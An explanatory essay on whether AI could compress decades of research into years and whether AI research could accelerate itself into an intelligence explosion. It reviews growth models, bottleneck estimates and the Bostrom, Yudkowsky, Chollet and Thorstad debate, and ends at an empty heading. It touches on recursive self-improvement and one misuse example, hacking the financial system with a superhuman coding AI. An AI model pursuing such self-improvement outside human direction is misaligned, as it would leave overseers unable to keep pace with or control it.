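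In computing and AI, the known limits are far above what people have achieved. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull, and its fastest signals travel at little more than 100 metres per second. A data centre has none of these restrictions, so there is no physical reason to expect machine intelligence to stop at the human level.

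## Estimating how far and how fast a larger research effort would go

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of research in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, according to MIT FutureTech's *Can Academic Science Keep Up with the AI Frontier?* (2026). Research in those fields would go about ten times faster. Falling research productivity does not rule this out, because the estimate compares AI with human researchers, who would face the same increasingly hard problems. Whether the estimate is plausible depends on how much research effort AI can supply and how much of research is thinking.

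### A century of progress in ten years

The idea production function shows how much effort such a speed requires. Rearranging it and adding up over time gives:

(A₁^β − A₀^β) / β = δ × (sum of S^λ over the years)

Here A₀ is the technology's starting level and A₁ its final level. The left-hand side depends only on these two levels, so getting from one to the other always takes the same sum of S^λ, whether people spend a century on it or an AI spends a decade. This sum is the cumulative effective effort, which equals the total number of researcher-years if λ is 1.

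To match a century of human progress in a decade, an AI must accumulate as much effective effort in 10 years as people would in 100. Suppose first that human effort would have stayed at today's level. An AI that works at m times that level accumulates 10 × m^λ years' worth of human effective effort in a decade, so m^λ has to be 10. That means 10 times today's effort if λ is 1, and about 22 times if λ is 0.75.

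The target is much higher if human effort would have kept growing. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that American research effort grew by about 4.3 percent a year after 1930. If that continued for a century, people would end up doing 74 times as much research a year as they do now. With λ at 1, the total for the century, in years of work at today's level, would be:

(e^4.3 − 1) / 0.043 ≈ 1,690

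An AI would have to do 169 years' worth of today's research in each of its ten years.

| λ | AI effort needed if human effort stays constant | AI effort needed if human effort grows 4.3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times today's | about 170 times |
| 0.75 | about 22 times | about 315 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | about 1,240 times |

People usually mean the last column when they talk about a century of progress at the current pace. But for people alone to supply that much effort, the number of full-time researchers worldwide would have to grow from about 10 million to about 740 million. Since populations are likely to shrink, the middle column may be closer to what human science would achieve without AI.

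Total progress also differs greatly between the two columns. If β is 3, λ is 1 and productivity growth starts at 1 percent a year, productivity multiplies by 1.59 over a century of constant effort and by 3.7 over a century of growing effort.

The difficulty parameter β cancels out of the comparison, so it does not appear in the table. With a β of 3 and constant human effort, the economy's first two doublings of productivity take about 230 and 1,900 years. An AI with ten times the effective effort would take a tenth as long for each, or about 23 and 190 years. The rising difficulty of finding ideas therefore does not by itself limit how much faster an AI could be than people.

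### How large a lead the extra effort would buy

β matters a great deal for how much better the AI's technology would be. At any given moment, the AI's lead over what people alone would have reached is roughly:

A_AI / A_human = (E_AI / E_human)^(1/β)

E is the total effective effort a field has received since it began. If E were 100 times as large, the AI's technology would be about 4.6 times as good if β is 3, and 10^10 times as good if β is 0.2.

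A 4.6-fold lead in productivity is larger than the gain the United States made between the 1930s and the 2000s, when total factor productivity roughly tripled over a period that brought antibiotics, jet aircraft and computers. The lead of 10^10 is much less believable, because it would leave a chip with only about 50 silicon atoms per transistor.

Either lead would also take time to build up, because the AI and the people would both start from existing research. With a β of 3 and growth of 1 percent a year, that research is worth about 33 years of work at today's level. After ten years at 100 times the effective effort, the AI would have 1,033 years' worth and the people 43. That ratio of 24 gives a 2.9-fold lead.

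So an AI could have technology that people would take a very long time to reach, even if it is only a few times more advanced than theirs. This partly supports Thorstad, whose argument is about advances of many orders of magnitude. With a β of 3, a hundredfold lead requires a million times the cumulative effective effort.

### How much effort AI could supply

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) tries to project AI's research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would contribute as much. When it was written, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year as the year before. The world's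 human research effort grows by at most 4 percent a year.

The projections begin when AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers combined. In the conservative scenario, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs, but efficiency still improves 2.5-fold a year and the computing power for running models doubles each year. AI's contribution to research then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. The aggressive scenario gives a 10^14-fold increase, partly because AI also speeds up its own development.

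MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, so 100 times the effort makes research only about 30 times as fast. They think λ might be closer to 1 for AI, because copies of an AI would not become less able as their number grew. They cite a 2024 paper by Ekerdt and Wu, which attributes about half of the apparent duplication in research to a fall in researchers' average ability as the profession grows.

They calculate that making a century of progress in a decade requires research effort to reach at least 600 times its starting level by the end of the decade. This figure is higher than the 315 in the table mainly because they assume effort grows during the decade, so its final level must be above its average. Compounding their growth rate continuously, as the equation requires, gives about 1,200, and a smooth climb from today's level gives about 2,700. All of these figures are far below ten million.

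In their conservative scenario, the decade brings more than 300 years of progress, and the technology level rises about 50-fold. Solving the same equation exactly gives slightly less than 300 years, but this doesn't change their conclusion that advanced AI will probably drive a century of technological development in under a decade.

Human research effort keeps growing by 4 percent a year during the 300 years, so it multiplies more than 100,000-fold. If human effort stayed at today's level, people would need well over 100,000 years to make the same progress. Claims about "years of progress" are therefore hard to interpret unless they specify how much research people would have done in those years.

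The estimate also assumes that λ stays at 0.75 while effort grows ten millionfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an alternative, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which each extra researcher is less useful than the last because more of the remaining work has to happen in sequence. Progress then rises with the logarithm of effort. Ten million times the effort raises productivity growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, which is 13 times as fast, compared with about 180,000 times if λ stays at 0.75. They concede that once ideas also get harder to find, a century of progress in a decade no longer clearly follows. No field has ever expanded on anything like this scale, so historical estimates of λ offer little help in choosing between the two versions.

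### What thinking cannot replace

The calculation so far treats research as if it were all thinking. But a chemist with a good idea still needs a laboratory, materials and time for the reaction to run, and an AI researcher needs computing power to train test models. Each generation of particle colliders and chip factories has also cost much more than the last.

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula:

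R = [a T^ρ + (1 − a) X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The symbols are:

- R, research output, which takes the place of S in the idea production function.
- T, the amount of thinking.
- X, the amount of experiments and equipment.
- a, the weight on thinking, between 0 and 1.
- σ, the elasticity of substitution: how easily one input replaces the other. If thinking becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to equipment, a laboratory that minimises its costs raises its ratio of thinking to equipment by σ percent.

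R, T and X all equal 1 today. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so T^ρ shrinks towards zero as thinking grows. With equipment fixed, research output then approaches a maximum:

R_max = X × (1 / (1 − a))^(σ/(1−σ))

For example, suppose σ is 0.61 and the two inputs have equal weight. Ten times as much thinking then raises research output 2.1-fold, 100 times as much raises it 2.7-fold, and unlimited thinking raises it only about threefold.

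| Elasticity σ | Largest possible rise in output, thinking weighted 1/2 | Largest possible rise in output, thinking weighted 9/10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.61 | 3-fold | 37-fold |
| 0.75 | 8-fold | 1,000-fold |
| 0.9 | 512-fold | 10^9-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Small changes in σ make an enormous difference when it is close to 1. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) sets the elasticity of substitution between computing power and scientists at exactly 1 in its main model, so a fixed number of scientists could not hold research back forever. It also considers the case where scientists are harder to replace, in which the best plan might be to invest more in them.

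The limit also depends on the weight on thinking. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways AI can improve. It can do the same research tasks with less computing power, which increases T in the formula but doesn't change the limit. It can also learn to do tasks that only people could do before, which can raise the limit. If σ is 0.61 and AI takes over enough tasks to raise the weight on thinking from 1/2 to 9/10, the limit rises from 3-fold to 37-fold.

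This limits how fast technology improves, but not how far. With unlimited thinking and fixed equipment, research output would stay at three times today's level, and the technology would eventually pass any given level, as it does under any constant effort. If λ is 1, a century of progress at today's effort would take about 33 years. The limit is proportional to X, so doubling a laboratory's equipment doubles its maximum speed.

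The formula leaves out the time spent waiting for results. If a treatment needs four five-year trials, and the design of each depends on the results of the one before, the trials take 20 years however many clinics take part. More thinking could shorten this only by making some trials unnecessary or by leading to an earlier sign of whether the treatment works.

### How strong the bottlenecks are

The same formula can describe an economy in which machines do some tasks and people do others. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used it in 2019 to study AI. They emphasised that essential tasks that are hard to improve may constrain growth even when machines do most of the others. They also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. AI's effect on growth therefore depends heavily on whether the last few tasks still need people.

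Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) quantifies this argument. Jones has elsewhere called such tasks "weak links." Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts one of his illustrations, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when a failed rubber seal destroyed the whole craft.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At that value, even infinite productivity in all the work that software does today would raise US output by less than 2 percent. If AI also did all cognitive work with infinite productivity, and that work made up a third of the economy, output would rise by only about 18 percent. With an elasticity of 0.5 it would rise by 50 percent, and with 0.75 it would more than triple.

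They then simulate an economy in which automation and new ideas each produce more of the other, with ideas getting harder to find at a β of 3. If automation continues as it has in the past, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 percent by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

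The slower simulation gives almost the same results for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or 3 percent of tasks will always need people. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls to about 0.5 percent a year in the second. This kind of permanent weak link is therefore as hard to detect in advance as a distant ceiling.

These simulations illustrate weak links better than they forecast research. In them, a single process automates the production of both goods and ideas, so research cannot be automated much sooner than care work or building repairs, although AI seems much closer to doing research than either of those. The historical estimates are also fragile. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by querying ChatGPT, an approach they call "heroic", and found that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true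 rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come sooner than Jones and Tonetti consider, and therefore expects economic growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between the two camps to how seriously they take weak links. Jones also warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the risks. Someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, for example by using an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system.

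All of this evidence is about the whole economy. For AI research itself, the main question is whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research* explains that the best-known earlier estimate came from manufacturing plants, and that nobody knows how well it applies to AI. More thinking might help researchers make progress with less computing power, but they eventually have to test their ideas in experiments that use a lot of it.

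Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on AI companies, using changes in the price of computing power relative to researchers' wages. They did this in two ways and got opposite results:

- When they counted the computing power that companies used for research, the elasticity was 2.58. Thinking and computing power are then good substitutes, and there is no speed limit.
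- When they counted how many experiments near the scale of the largest models that computing power could pay for, the elasticity was −0.10. A true elasticity cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically compatible with zero. More thinking without more experiments would then add almost nothing.

The results differ because the largest models keep growing. Suppose a company's research computing power grows tenfold while the computing power needed to train a leading model grows twentyfold. The company has ten times as much computing power but can run only half as many full-scale experiments. The first estimate is right if lessons from small models carry over to large ones, and the second is right if researchers have to test their ideas at full scale. The truth is probably in between, since some improvements work at every size and others fail in larger models.

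Neither estimate is precise enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu warn that their analysis cannot separate the effect of prices from the other reasons companies expanded their training, and that it treats all researchers as equally good. Whitfill has also suggested that the elasticity may change over time. If it started above 1 and later fell below 1, progress would speed up for a while and then slow.

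Scientists in other fields already report some signs of a bottleneck. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026). The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and most of that time went back into research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble notes in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). The scientists also reported spending substantial time checking AI output.

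A laboratory's backlog of untested ideas can grow even while AI speeds up its research. Suppose a laboratory used to have 20 ideas a year and test 10 of them, and now has 40 and tests 12. Its backlog grows by 28 ideas a year instead of 10, but it also tests two more ideas a year. If it can recognise the more promising ideas, the 12 it picks from 40 should also be better than the 10 it used to pick from 20. The survey shows that ideas are arriving faster than many laboratories can test them, as the constant-elasticity formula predicts when σ is low, but it cannot show how low σ is.

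Records of how scientists use AI support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions with the company's Claude models. According to the Korean forum summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), gathering data takes up 28.6 percent of research time but accounted for only about 12 percent of the sessions, and scientists hardly used Claude for physical tasks.

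Anthropic also modelled how much AI could raise research output. In statistics and computer science, current models could roughly double it, and automating every non-physical step could raise it 15- or 16-fold. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry. These figures are scenarios, not forecasts, and they come from a company that sells the models. But even the highest is far below the 180,000-fold speed-up that MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation gives for a ten-millionfold increase in effort.

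In a survey reported in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But the respondents had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and discovery could speed up while still facing a strict limit on how fast it can go.

### Getting around the bottlenecks

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments, equipment and waiting would make progress slower than their equation predicts, but doubt that these would prevent a century's worth of development in a decade. One reason is that some fields need few experiments. Rapid progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for slow progress in drug development or particle physics, since the overall rate is an average.

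This works if we are counting discoveries. It is less convincing for living standards, because much new mathematics does not make up for a lack of new medicines. It also does not support Amodei's estimate, which is specifically about biology and medicine.

They also argue that AI could learn much more from each experiment. If equipment were scarce and thinking abundant, it would be worth using the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choose the best experiments and analyse the results. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* reports similar views from interviews with AI researchers, who expected computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck but thought AI could use it much better, for example by running smaller experiments and setting better priorities. They guessed that AI progress might become 2 to 20 times as fast.

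The elasticity should already reflect some of this, because better experimental design is one of the main ways thinking replaces equipment. But estimates based on human researchers may not capture all of it, since no laboratory has ever been able to spend centuries of thought on a single experiment. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that thinking probably replaces computing power more easily in AI research than one input replaces another in the industries economists have studied. That is plausible, although Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is evidence against it.

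Simulations could replace some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse's best example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins and has produced more than 200 million predictions. They estimate that laboratories working at their present rate would have needed 80 years to do what AlphaFold did in one. They acknowledge that a predicted shape lacks some details an experiment can reveal, including some that matter for designing drugs.

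AlphaFold also learned from many thousands of protein structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories over several decades. This pattern seems common. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI's clearest scientific breakthroughs cluster in fields that already had good data, and that testing results by experiment remains expensive and slow. AI can extend existing data at very little cost, but where there are none, someone has to run the experiments first. A simulation cannot reveal a side effect or a particle that nobody knew to include.

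The most direct way to raise the speed limit is to build more equipment, first by moving people into laboratory work under the direction of AI and later by using robots. In the formula, if thinking is unlimited, σ is 0.61, the two inputs have equal weight and λ is 1, the world's stock of research equipment would have to grow by about 23 percent a year to match a century of constant human effort in a decade. It would end up eight times as large. To match a century in which human effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, equipment would have to grow by 79 percent a year over the decade and end up more than 300 times as large.

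If AI also learned twice as much from each experiment, beyond what the elasticity already reflects, the required growth would fall to about 10 percent a year in the first case and 64 percent in the second. Ten percent a year seems achievable in most fields if a society made it a priority. The higher rates are possible in some fields but very hard to imagine in others. Computing power for running AI was growing by about 150 percent a year when MacAskill and Moorhouse made their estimates, but nobody has expanded hospitals, particle colliders or the number of volunteers for drug trials nearly that fast.

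## Deciding whether AI research could pay its own rising cost

Each discovery in AI research could supply some of the extra effort that the next one requires, because the product of AI research may itself be able to do research. If better software halves the computing power that an AI researcher needs, the same data centre can run twice as many of them. Human science also gets some help from its own results, since discoveries make countries richer and laboratories better equipped. But a better battery does not produce more battery researchers, and a new researcher still takes more than twenty years to raise and train.

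### The condition for progress to speed itself up

Let A be the number of AI researchers of a given ability that a fixed stock of hardware can run, and suppose that they do all the research. Research effort S is then proportional to A, so S = cA for some constant c. Putting this into the percentage form of the idea production function gives:

g = δ S^λ A^(−β) = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

Better software raises growth by supplying more researchers, which contributes A^λ, and lowers it by using up the easier ideas, which contributes A^(−β). Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the return to research, r, is above one:

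r = λ / β

Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Without the feedback, the factor would be 2^β. λ is 1 in the table.

| β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last, without feedback | With feedback | Time for five doublings with feedback, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 years |
| 3 | 0.33 | 8 | 4 | 341 years |

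Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, yet progress speeds up in the first, stays steady in the second and nearly stops in the third. We therefore cannot tell whether AI research would speed itself up just from the finding that β is above zero, because the answer depends on how large β is compared with λ.

In the first row, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that A would become infinite after 3.4 years. This cannot happen, so r must eventually fall below one as software approaches its physical limits.

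Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the condition with an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. The dividing line is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the one before.

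The return r also avoids a problem with β, whose value depends on how software is measured. Measuring software by A² instead of A would halve the fitted β, but the number of AI researchers would then rise only with the square root of the new measure, and the two changes would cancel.

We can also estimate r before AI does any research. If research effort grows by n percent a year, the steady growth rate of software efficiency is g = λn/β, so r = g/n. This assumes that human and AI researchers have the same λ.

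### The case that self-improvement would fizzle

In a 2017 essay quoted in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science is already a self-improving system. Discoveries give scientists better tools, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially. Yet he judges that physics advanced about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. Since science is perhaps the closest thing we have to a self-improving AI, he expects AI to progress steadily too, without an explosion.

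Five years earlier, *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) had supported this view with a simulation. In it, a field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each uses a fixed amount of effort to make the remaining discoveries with the greatest total impact. On average, the first researcher contributes 801 units of impact, the second 310 and the third 246.

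Chollet then modelled an AI that works faster as its knowledge grows, but whose discoveries shrink by a constant factor each time. Its total knowledge approaches a limit, so its speed does too, and progress falls towards zero. This result cannot be evidence for a ceiling because it assumes one: as Chollet acknowledges, it depends on a finite supply of discoveries.

The simulation also gives a milder decline than the AI model assumes. The total impact after one, two and three researchers is 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which is nearly proportional to the square root of the number of researchers. A square-root law corresponds to a β of 2, or an r of 1/2 if λ is 1. An AI whose research capacity rose in proportion to its knowledge would then keep improving by the same absolute amount each year, though by a shrinking percentage, until the supply of discoveries ran low.

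Chollet's historical observation is harder to dismiss, but it leaves r undetermined because it doesn't measure how much each advance would add to an AI's research capacity. Suppose a field makes ten equally impressive advances each time its cumulative effort doubles. If each advance lets a computer run 5 percent more AI researchers, ten advances produce about 0.7 doublings in the number of researchers, so r is about 0.7 and progress slows. If each lets it run 10 percent more, r is about 1.4 and progress speeds up. The field's history could look equally steady in both cases.

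Thorstad argues that easy ideas run out no matter who does the research. This is right about β, but r also depends on how many researchers each improvement adds.

One of Thorstad's main targets is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom calculates how fast an AI's intelligence grows by dividing the design effort applied to it by its "recalcitrance", the effort needed to raise its intelligence by one unit. In Bostrom's model, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite in 18. Bostrom supports the inverse relationship with Moore's law, assuming that computing capacity doubled every 18 months with roughly constant effort.

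Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since research on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The correction is fair but makes little difference to the model. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit, and the effort needed for each extra transistor on a chip still fell about 64,000-fold over the same period. Bostrom's assumption implies a β of zero, while the chip data give 0.2. If an AI's research capacity rose in proportion to chip density, r would still be about 5.

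Thorstad's conclusion therefore depends on a separate argument that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear improvements in performance.

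This is a strong objection to the claim that a single AI would become orders of magnitude more intelligent. It is a weaker objection to the claim that running more AIs would speed up research, because twice the computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI even if none of them becomes more intelligent. However, more copies help only with work that the AI can already do.

Thorstad also warns against assuming that accelerating growth will last. In 1960, researchers fitted a curve to data on the world's population, and the curve reached infinity in 2026. Demographers now expect the population to level off or even shrink. Similarly, even if r is above one today, it might not stay above one after AI has improved a thousandfold.

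### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has argued since the 1990s that an intelligence explosion is possible. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he says the central question is about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it has to improve itself.

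The paper compares this with a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, the reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons still doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky describes three possibilities for AI:

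- In a "fizzle", exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains, so reinvestment soon adds almost nothing.
- In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up a world economy in which no single AI matters much. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted that the economy would then double every month to every year.
- In an "explosion", an AI improves itself so quickly that it leaves human ability far behind.

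The comparison with a reactor leaves out rising difficulty. A chain reaction with a constant k slightly above 1 grows at a steady percentage rate. Because ideas get harder to find, AI research on fixed hardware would grow at a steady percentage rate only if r were exactly 1.

Yudkowsky's first reply to arguments from history is that human researchers have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains. Agriculture, writing and computers all made people more productive, but nobody used them to build a larger or faster brain. Human researchers have therefore faced the rising difficulty that an AI would face, but without most of the feedback that might offset it.

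Another reply is a thought experiment in which the engineers who design computers run on those computers. If human engineers double computing speed every 18 months, engineers who are twice as fast should need only 9 months for the next doubling and 4.5 for the one after, which would make computers infinitely fast after 36 months. Yudkowsky doesn't take these figures literally, but argues that if difficulty rose steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could not have achieved exponential growth either.

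That would be right if the number of engineers had stayed the same. But when research effort grows exponentially, a technology with a β of 3 can also grow exponentially, even though its growth would slow if it had to supply its own researchers. The argument works for chips because chip density grew about five times as fast as research effort.

The deepest disagreement is about why science has needed so much more effort. Yudkowsky accepts that many fields may have made only constant progress each year despite exponentially growing investment, but suspects that social factors dilute researchers' contributions about as fast as new researchers arrive. In the 2017 reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky blames human bureaucracies and cites Garry Kasparov's chess win against thousands of players who coordinated online as an example of how inefficiently people often combine their thinking. A unified AI might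 avoid this problem.

In the growth equation, Yudkowsky attributes much of the problem to a low λ, while Chollet and Thorstad attribute it to a high β. Suppose the historical record gives an r of 0.8 for human researchers. If λ was 1/2, β must be 0.625, and AI researchers who did not duplicate each other's work would have an r of 1.6. If λ was already 1, β must be 1.25, and r would stay at 0.8. Both explanations fit the historical data, so the two sides can agree on the data and still expect opposite results.

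It is unclear whether AI researchers would duplicate less work than human researchers. They could share what they know instantly, but copies of one model might tend to have the same ideas.

Even if AI research never speeds itself up, switching from human to AI researchers could bring a large one-time jump in speed. MIRI's reply suggests that making AI researchers think 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.57. Progress would be extremely fast at first, but it would keep accelerating only if β were below 0.57.

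Thorstad's remaining disagreement with Yudkowsky is about the burden of proof. Thorstad considers sustained acceleration an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, whereas Yudkowsky thinks we should expect research to speed up when researchers can use its results to improve themselves. Data on AI software are a better guide than either presumption.

### Estimates from AI software

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of r from several kinds of software. Most came from the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in research effort.

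| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| AI that learns by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's fields, but the estimate for it has a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. They made the last estimate themselves, and warn that it is very rough. They divided a typical efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by the annual growth of about 7 percent in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates.

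Eth and Davidson then adjusted the estimates for gains missing from the data. Developers improve AI after its main training, for example by giving it better tools, and they think this could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities could plausibly raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess for r is therefore between 1 and 4.

However, researchers made these gains while their computing power was growing, and with fixed hardware they would have less of it for experiments than the trend implies. Eth and Davidson therefore lower their range to between 0.5 and 2, and conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is at least decently likely if hardware stays constant. The data are compatible with that view, but the adjustments are mostly judgement, and the final range allows either outcome.

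Training time could also slow the feedback, because the largest models take months to train. Eth and Davidson argue that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut training time to a third and still allow a model to use ten times as much effective computation. Splitting the gains this way would delay an acceleration but not necessarily prevent it, as long as developers can keep shortening training while making better models.

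### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

These estimates treat many weak researchers as equivalent to a smaller number of strong ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli points out that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency, how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

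If only efficiency improves, progress eventually has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the AI takes on more tasks but has to spread the same computing power across them. Tadepalli shows that self-sustaining acceleration requires both of these returns to be above one:

r_E = λη / β

r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

A is now a general measure of AI technology. When A rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only people can do falls by μ percent. As in the constant-elasticity formula, σ measures how easily one kind of research work replaces another.

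The capability return includes σ because the remaining human tasks limit research more when other work cannot replace them. With σ at 0.61 and unlimited AI labour, research output could reach at most about 6 times what people achieve alone if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times if it can do nine-tenths. These limits are high partly because people can move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones.

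To estimate capability, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, an organisation that times skilled people on tasks and finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Since 2023, that length has doubled every 131 days for the best models. From the spread of task lengths in the tests, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli then removes the part of the trend that came from more computing power and estimates a capability return of 3.45, with a 95 percent interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

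The evidence for this estimate is weak. The 60 percent figure comes from only 15 tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. Including every task longer than one hour lowers the share to about 30 percent. The test tasks also have clearer goals and more automatic scoring than most research. If long research projects are harder for AI than long test tasks, the capability return could be much lower.

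The efficiency return is only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. It is the yearly growth rate of efficiency (0.92) divided by that of research staff at leading AI companies (0.86). Both growth rates are in natural logarithms, so 0.69 would mean doubling each year.

### Why efficiency is so uncertain

The 0.92 figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The last column shows the efficiency return if each estimate were used alone.

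| What the estimate measures | Yearly growth of efficiency | Weight | Efficiency return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power needed to train an image recogniser to a fixed standard | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on the size of the model | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

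The first row is closest to what the model needs, because how efficiently AI runs determines how many AI researchers a data centre can run. But the estimate is based on a small set of openly available AI models over less than two years. The last row comes from a study that retrained older models with and without particular innovations. Most of the measured improvement since 2012 came from innovations that help large models more than small ones.

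The last row deserves more attention than its weight suggests. If past innovations became so valuable because models kept growing, efficiency might improve much more slowly once hardware stopped growing. With a return of 0.10, each doubling of efficiency would take hundreds of times as long as the one before. But researchers might find innovations that work at whatever model size their hardware allows.

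The growth of research effort is also uncertain. Tadepalli counts staff at leading companies, whose number more than doubled each year. Including computing power for experiments would lower the efficiency return to 0.8. Research and engineering staff across the AI sector grew by only about 23 percent a year, and using that figure would raise the return to about 4.4. The paper's range for research effort covers the alternative that includes computing power but not the sector-wide one.

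Of 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs, 56 percent produced an efficiency return above one, 85 percent produced a capability return above one, and 49 percent produced both. Tadepalli stresses that the 49 percent figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, so it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

Efficiency was the lower of the two returns in 80 percent of the simulations. Learning efficiency's true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether progress speeds itself up, compared with 24 percent for all the other inputs together. When the simulations were ranked by efficiency growth, self-sustaining acceleration happened in none of the slowest fifth and 85 percent of the fastest fifth.

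Other published estimates are similarly close to the threshold. The central values that Tadepalli lists run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models, apart from Eth and Davidson's wider range of 1 to 4. The estimate for language models is probably the most relevant, and its interval of 1.07 to 3.21 is entirely above one. But it also comes from a period when computing power was growing quickly.

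Tadepalli's model leaves out some important influences, which could make acceleration either more or less likely. It doesn't include a shortage of computing power for experiments, and such a shortage could make acceleration less likely. It also reserves some tasks permanently for people, although AI might eventually automate research completely. If an AI became far better than any person at choosing research directions, this would appear in the model only as greater efficiency at that task. The model also holds hardware fixed, although companies would almost certainly keep building more.

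### How much depends on being above one

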